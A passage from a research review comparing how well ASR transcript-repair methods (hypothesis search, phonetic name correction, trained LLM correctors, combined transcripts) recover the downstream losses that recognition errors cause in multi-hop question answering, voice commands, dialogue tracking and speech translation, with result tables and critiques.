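Bao tested two repairs on questions whose answers are spread over several documents, such as which of two films' directors was born earlier. The system has to find both films, then their directors, then the directors' birth dates, so a wrong name in the question can lead every later search to the wrong documents.

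A speech synthesiser read 1,000 questions from each of three collections (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue) in US, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents, with one voice per accent. Whisper large-v3 transcribed them, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the documents that a retrieval system found. Bao compared two ways of searching:

- Simple search takes the ten passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's.
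- Graph search, using a system called HippoRAG2, links documents that share names and follows the links from the names in the question.

Each also ran in an iterative version, in which the model writes a line of reasoning and a new query after each search, for up to three rounds. The table shows how much F1 fell when the true text was replaced with transcripts of the Nigerian voice, which had the highest WER in all three collections.

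| | HotpotQA (WER 14.5%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (WER 17.1%) | MuSiQue (WER 7.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.617 to 0.513 | 0.468 to 0.331 | 0.282 to 0.239 |
| Simple, iterative | 0.638 to 0.523 | 0.516 to 0.339 | 0.306 to 0.243 |
| Graph | 0.711 to 0.595 | 0.583 to 0.421 | 0.355 to 0.287 |
| Graph, iterative | 0.730 to 0.588 | 0.645 to 0.450 | 0.381 to 0.309 |

The most elaborate system lost the most F1 on every dataset. Its loss exceeded simple search's by 36.5% on HotpotQA, 42.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 67.4% on MuSiQue. Bao concludes that elaborate retrieval amplifies recognition errors.

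The elaborate systems lost more partly because they had higher scores to begin with. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, simple search and iterative graph search lost similar shares of their true-text scores, 29.3% and 30.2%. Graph search without iteration lost a slightly smaller share than simple search on two of the three collections. The difference also depends on the accent. With the US voice on HotpotQA, all four systems lost between 0.041 and 0.044. Even with the Nigerian voice, both graph systems answered better than simple search on every collection.

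Iteration can help at first. One extra round on HotpotQA reduced simple search's loss from 0.104 to 0.096, because the first documents may contain the correct name, which the model can then use in its next query. By the third round, the loss rose to 0.115. Three rounds raised graph search's loss from 0.116 to 0.142.

Bao also examined the questions that a system answered correctly from the true text but not from the transcript. Transcription had changed at least one name in 87% to 96% of these cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 67% to 82% on HotpotQA and 54% to 78% on MuSiQue. In one question, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay". Simple search led to the wrong film. Graph search got half the credit because "Vijay" still pointed to the right documents, but its iterative version searched for the wrong name and scored nothing.

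These percentages probably overstate how often names caused the failure. The program that sorted the errors treated any altered capitalised word as a name. Whisper also changed 43.8% of all names in the Nigerian recordings of 2WikiMultiHopQA, so many questions outside this group must have contained a changed name too.

Bao tried the repairs only where the losses were largest, on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the Nigerian voice. The first repair searches with each of Whisper's five hypotheses and gives GPT-4o-mini all the documents found, up to a fixed limit. The second, phonetic correction, looks for names in the transcript and compares each with an index of the titles and names in the document collection. It first finds entries that sound similar, then accepts the one with the closest spelling if it scores above 75 out of 100. Otherwise, it searches the whole index and requires a score above 85.

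| | True text | Raw ASR text | Five hypotheses | Recovered share | Phonetic correction | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.468 | 0.331 | 0.328 | −2.2% | 0.337 | 4.4% |
| Simple, iterative | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.337 | −1.1% | 0.347 | 4.5% |
| Graph | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.425 | 2.5% | 0.439 | 11.1% |
| Graph, iterative | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.448 | −1.0% | 0.464 | 7.2% |

Searching with five hypotheses barely helped. Bao attributes this to all five containing the same damaged names. That fits the other evidence on samples from a single recogniser, but Bao does not report how often a hypothesis had the right name. Alternatively, some searches may have found the right documents, but documents from the other searches filled the available space.

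Phonetic correction did better, though its index was built from the documents that contained the answers. Its thresholds explain some of the failures. On its spelling scale, "Hanuman Patil Vijay", the transcript of the US voice, scores about 95 against the true title, but "Honourable Peter Vijay" scores only about 63. The method can therefore correct the one-letter error but not the more harmful one. It also corrects only the original question, not the queries that the iterative systems generate later.

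Both repairs are simple, and Bao did not test a language model as the corrector. The better one raised F1 by 0.018, while switching from simple search to graph search without any repair raised it by 0.090.

### Commands and airline questions

In the dysarthric speech study, Zheng and colleagues corrected transcripts with a language model they call a Judge-Editor agent. It reads five hypotheses, keeps the parts where they agree, and rewrites or combines the rest. They instructed it not to invent names or numbers. A small program then cuts off any phrase that the model has started to repeat.

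The paper's two main results cover only the 1,567 utterances whose 1-best contained an error. On these, Qwen2-7B reduced WER by 14.51% relative, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised F1 for details such as dates and names by 7.66 points.

The "correct" labels are the classifiers' own outputs on the true transcripts, so those transcripts score 100 by definition, which makes the share of the loss recovered easy to compute. Without correction, intent accuracy was 82.51%, a loss of 17.49 points, and F1 for details was 52.15, a loss of 47.85 points.

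| Corrector | Change in WER | Intent accuracy | Recovered share | F1 for details | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | −0.24 | 82.64 | 1% | 52.70 | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on ordinary speech | +2.27 | 83.34 | 5% | 53.45 | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on dysarthric speech | −3.19 | 85.45 | 17% | 57.85 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on dysarthric speech | −3.09 | 84.94 | 14% | 59.81 | 16% |

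The trained correctors removed about a seventh of the word errors and recovered a similar share of the downstream loss. However, the classifiers were trained on commands to a home assistant, and some of the utterances may not have been commands, in which case a changed label would mean little.

Zheng and colleagues report WER but no classifier scores for the 1,080 utterances that were already correct. These utterances start with a perfect score, so edits cannot raise it. The trained correctors introduced a few errors into these utterances, so the recovered share for the whole test set is probably slightly lower than the table shows.

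Zheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2-7B as a reranker that could only choose one of the five hypotheses. It lowered WER on the faulty utterances from 21.98% to 21.29%. A version that could only edit the 1-best lowered it to 21.41%, and the full corrector, which could do both, lowered it to 18.79%. The team didn't run the classifiers on the output of either restricted version.

Correction recovered a much larger share of the loss in the airline test from *HyPoradise*. The intent classifier was right for 94.9% of Whisper large-v2's top hypotheses, 97.4% of corrected transcripts and 97.9% of true ones, so correction recovered 2.5 of the 3.0 points lost, or 83%. *HyPoradise* does not name the corrector used in this test.

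That share is unstable because the loss was only three points. Using the second hypothesis instead of the first gave 95.5%, which recovered 20% of the loss, even though the third, fourth and fifth all did worse than the first. Airline questions also follow a few patterns, and the classifier was trained on true transcripts of such questions, so a corrector that restores the usual wording will suit it very well.

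### Assistants that know what the user may ask for

A voice assistant often has a short list of things the user is likely to say next. In *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025) used such lists to correct requests to an Alexa assistant for cooking and home improvement. Alexa's recogniser made an error in 4.1% of utterances, but 18.2% of conversations contained at least one error.

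The method first compares each of up to five hypotheses with the likely replies, such as the search results the assistant has just read out. If none matches closely, it searches the full list of tasks with each hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis whose best result is closest in meaning. If that fails too, it looks for a task or option that sounds like the 1-best and inserts the words of that task or option. GPT-3.5 wrote 160,000 alternative phrasings of the tasks in advance, so no large language model has to run during the conversation.

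In one case, the user said "How to tune electric guitar" and the recogniser returned "Cartoon electric guitar". The method changed this to "Tune an electric guitar". The wording was still wrong, but the assistant could find the right instructions. Asano and colleagues counted a correction as right if it matched the true transcript or the option the user wanted. They compared their method with an earlier one that matches transcripts to a list of names.

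| | Corrections that were right | Errors corrected | Correct utterances changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a task, earlier method | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Searching for a task, new method | 22% | 38% | 5% |
| Selecting an option, earlier method | 92% | 47% | 1% |
| Selecting an option, new method | 98% | 86% | 1% |
| Both, earlier method | 56% | 18% | 1% |
| Both, new method | 37% | 54% | 4% |

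The new method corrected three times as many errors, but most of the corrections it proposed were wrong. If 41 utterances in every 1,000 contain an error, the last row implies about 22 right corrections and 38 unnecessary ones. WER rose from 1.5% to 2.0%. Making these changes silently would not have been worthwhile, so the live assistant asked "Did you mean" followed by its suggestion. When a correction was mistaken, the user had to answer a question, but the assistant did not start the wrong task.

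The two parts of the method suited different requests. For searches, reranking alone corrected as many errors as the full method and made fewer false changes. For requests to select an option, removing the comparison by sound lowered the share of corrected errors by 23 percentage points. The most common reason for failure in searches was that every hypothesis had the key phrase wrong, which accounted for 41% of failures.

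Users rated their conversations 3.98 out of 5 on average if the assistant properly corrected errors, and 2.89 if it left errors uncorrected. This difference was significant after allowing for the length and date of the conversation. But users who had no errors gave only 3.13, which suggests that the users who received proper corrections differed in other ways too. Users who received a mistaken correction gave 2.29. Asano and colleagues conclude that mistaken corrections did no harm, because this score was not significantly different from that of users with uncorrected errors. The comparison with users who had no errors is more relevant, but the paper reports no test of it. It also reports no ratings or task results for true transcripts, so the share of the loss recovered cannot be calculated.

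The DSTC10 competition produced an early example of repair inside the downstream model. In *Robust Unstructured Knowledge Access in Conversational Dialogue with ASR Errors*, Tam, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to match a tourist's question to one of 95 groups of frequently asked questions. They corrupted words in clean training text, such as changing "wifi" to "wivi", using letter changes learned from the recogniser's confusion networks. BERT learned to restore the original words and classify the question at the same time, without passing a corrected transcript to another system.

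| Training | Right group chosen first | Right document chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Damaged text, classification only | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Damaged text, classification and restoring words | 93.3% | 78.1% |

Learning to restore the words helped more than exposure to damaged text alone. However, the test set was only half of 263 conversations, and the results use a single random seed. On the competition's official test of 1,988 dialogues, the submitted system chose the right document 71.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the organisers' baseline. The two systems differed in many ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to self-correction. Tam and colleagues report no score for true transcripts of the same conversations.

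In the next competition, DSTC11, systems had to track everything a user had asked for, such as the area and price of a hotel. According to *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (2022), many of the six teams corrected the transcripts and retrained their trackers on ASR text, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One entry, *Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues* (2023), corrected both the transcript and the values the tracker produced from it.

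*Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) comes closer to measuring the effect of correction alone. On human speech in the test set, name correction and some text normalisation raised the share of turns with every value right from 30.0% to 35.5% for one tracker and from 27.8% to 32.6% for another. Both still did worse than a tracker reading the true transcripts.

### Translation

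In *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025) corrected English transcripts before translating them into German with Tower 7B. They ran three versions of Whisper and the speech LLM Phi-4 on each recording. Llama 3 8B then combined the four transcripts into one, using the surrounding text as context. They had trained it for this task on the same recognisers' transcripts of synthesised speech.

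These results are for recorded conference talks. chrF2 counts shared letter sequences, while COMET and MetricX are trained models that rate translations. Higher scores are better, except on MetricX, where lower is better.

| Transcript | Translator | chrF2 | COMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True text | Tower 7B | 68.7 | 83.31 | 2.02 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Tower 7B | 66.1 | 81.01 | 2.46 |
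| Whisper large-v3 | Tower 7B, fine-tuned | 67.7 | 82.05 | 2.27 |
| Four transcripts combined | Tower 7B, fine-tuned | 68.0 | 83.07 | 2.01 |

Koneru and colleagues did not run the fine-tuned translator on the true text, so the exact share of the loss recovered is unknown. If recognition errors hurt its translations as much as they hurt the original Tower 7B's, combining the transcripts recovered about 12% of the loss in chrF2, 44% in COMET and 59% in MetricX.

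WER did not reliably predict translation quality in these tests. On a television series, the combined transcripts had a slightly higher WER than Whisper large-v3's (17.03% compared with 16.62%), but their translations were slightly better on both reported measures. On the conference talks, Phi-4 had the lowest WER, 9.71%, but its transcripts led to worse translations than Whisper's. Koneru and colleagues suspect the cause was Phi-4's inconsistent punctuation and capitalization, which WER ignores. Some of the benefit of combining transcripts may therefore have come from better punctuation instead of more accurate words.

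In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, the hypothesis that gave the best translation had the lowest WER in only 45% of cases. A reranker that always chose the transcript with the fewest errors would therefore often choose one that translates less well than another candidate.

### Summaries, clinical records and tool calls

No published experiment appears to repair transcripts with a working corrector and then score summaries made from them. Shapira and colleagues scored summaries of repaired transcripts, but used the true transcript to make the repairs. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) measured only the loss, on summaries of medical conversations in African-accented English. When a language model rated the summaries, those based on ASR text scored 2 to 5 points lower on average than those based on human transcripts. BERTScore showed no significant difference. With a loss that small, an experiment would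 need many conversations to measure reliably how much of it a corrector recovers.

Extracting facts for clinical records has the same gap. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct medical transcripts but reports only WER. In one set of medical consultations, correction lowered WER from 18.4% to 12.2% for Microsoft's Azure recogniser and from 20.7% to 15.3% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B. It hardly changed WER for the stronger Soniox recogniser (12.0% to 11.7%) and raised it from 9.3% to 10.4% when Gemini corrected its own transcripts. These figures don't show whether the corrected words were drug names and doses or ordinary conversation.

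Tool calling is the most serious omission in the published research. Wang and colleagues measured how much recognition errors lower its accuracy, but nobody seems to have published how much of that loss reranking or correction would recover.

### Why the recovered shares differ

The table brings together the recovered shares for transcript repair. The translation figures are estimates.

| Repair | Recogniser | Task | Recovered share |
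|---|---|---|---|
| Search with five hypotheses (Bao) | Whisper large-v3 | Answering from several documents | −2% to 3% |
| Phonetic correction of names (Bao) | Whisper large-v3 | Answering from several documents | 4% to 11% |
| Zero-shot correction (Zheng and colleagues) | Whisper large-v2, adapted | Intents and details | 1% |
| Trained correction (Zheng and colleagues) | Whisper large-v2, adapted | Intents and details | 10% to 17% |
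| Combined transcripts (Koneru and colleagues) | Three versions of Whisper and Phi-4 | Translation | 12% to 59% |
| Correction of five-best lists (*HyPoradise*) | Whisper large-v2 | Airline intents | 83% |

How much the methods recover depends partly on the kind of error. A few keywords can reveal the intent of an airline question, but a question about an obscure film depends on the title, which the corrector may not be able to recover from any hypothesis. The dysarthric utterances fall in between, although on them the trained correctors recovered about as much of the loss in details as in intents.

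Training made a large difference in the one study that isolates its effect. With the same recogniser and five-best lists, zero-shot Qwen2-7B recovered about 1% of the loss, and the trained version recovered 12% to 17%. Training on another kind of speech helped much less, as the Llama-2-7B corrector trained on ordinary speech shows. Koneru and colleagues also trained their corrector on the recognisers' own errors, while neither of Bao's repairs used training.

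Context also helps, but a short list of possibilities helps far more than a long one. Asano and colleagues' method corrected 86% of errors when the user chose between a few options, and 38% when the user could ask for any of about 50,000 tasks. Bao's index is more like the second case because it contained every title and name in the document collection.

The effect of the recogniser's strength is less clear. Correction lowers WER less when the recogniser is already accurate, as Naderi and colleagues found with three sizes of Whisper. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend across different kinds of speech. The paper's corrector, MiniMax-M3, reads Whisper's five-best lists and a short file of rules, most of which are instructions to leave words unchanged. It closed 96% of the oracle gap on airline questions, where WER fell from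 7.9% to 4.9%, but on LibriSpeech's easier test set it raised WER from 1.8% to 1.9%.

The reported correlation between the recogniser's WER and the share of the gap closed is 0.90, but the figures listed for the nine kinds of speech give a correlation of only about 0.2. A corrector does seem to have little to gain when the WER is low, but it can also gain little when the WER is high. The interviews had the highest WER, at 25.6%, and improved by only 0.3 points.

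A higher WER does not always mean a larger downstream loss either. When Bao replaced Whisper with SeamlessM4T, WER on the Nigerian recordings of 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 17.1% to 28.0%, yet F1 changed by at most 0.019 for any of the four retrieval systems. The extra errors must have fallen mostly on words not needed for the searches. Removing all of these extra errors would cut WER by more than a third but could recover almost none of the downstream loss.

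Two of the rival approaches recovered larger shares of the loss in their own tests than most of these repairs did, though less than the 83% on airline intents. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on whole N-best lists and recovered up to 53%, partly because their training data was different. Peng, Ma and colleagues recovered 78% in a simulation by asking the speaker questions. Neither test scored a transcript corrector on the same task, so the larger shares may reflect easier tasks or, in the simulation, the extra speech.
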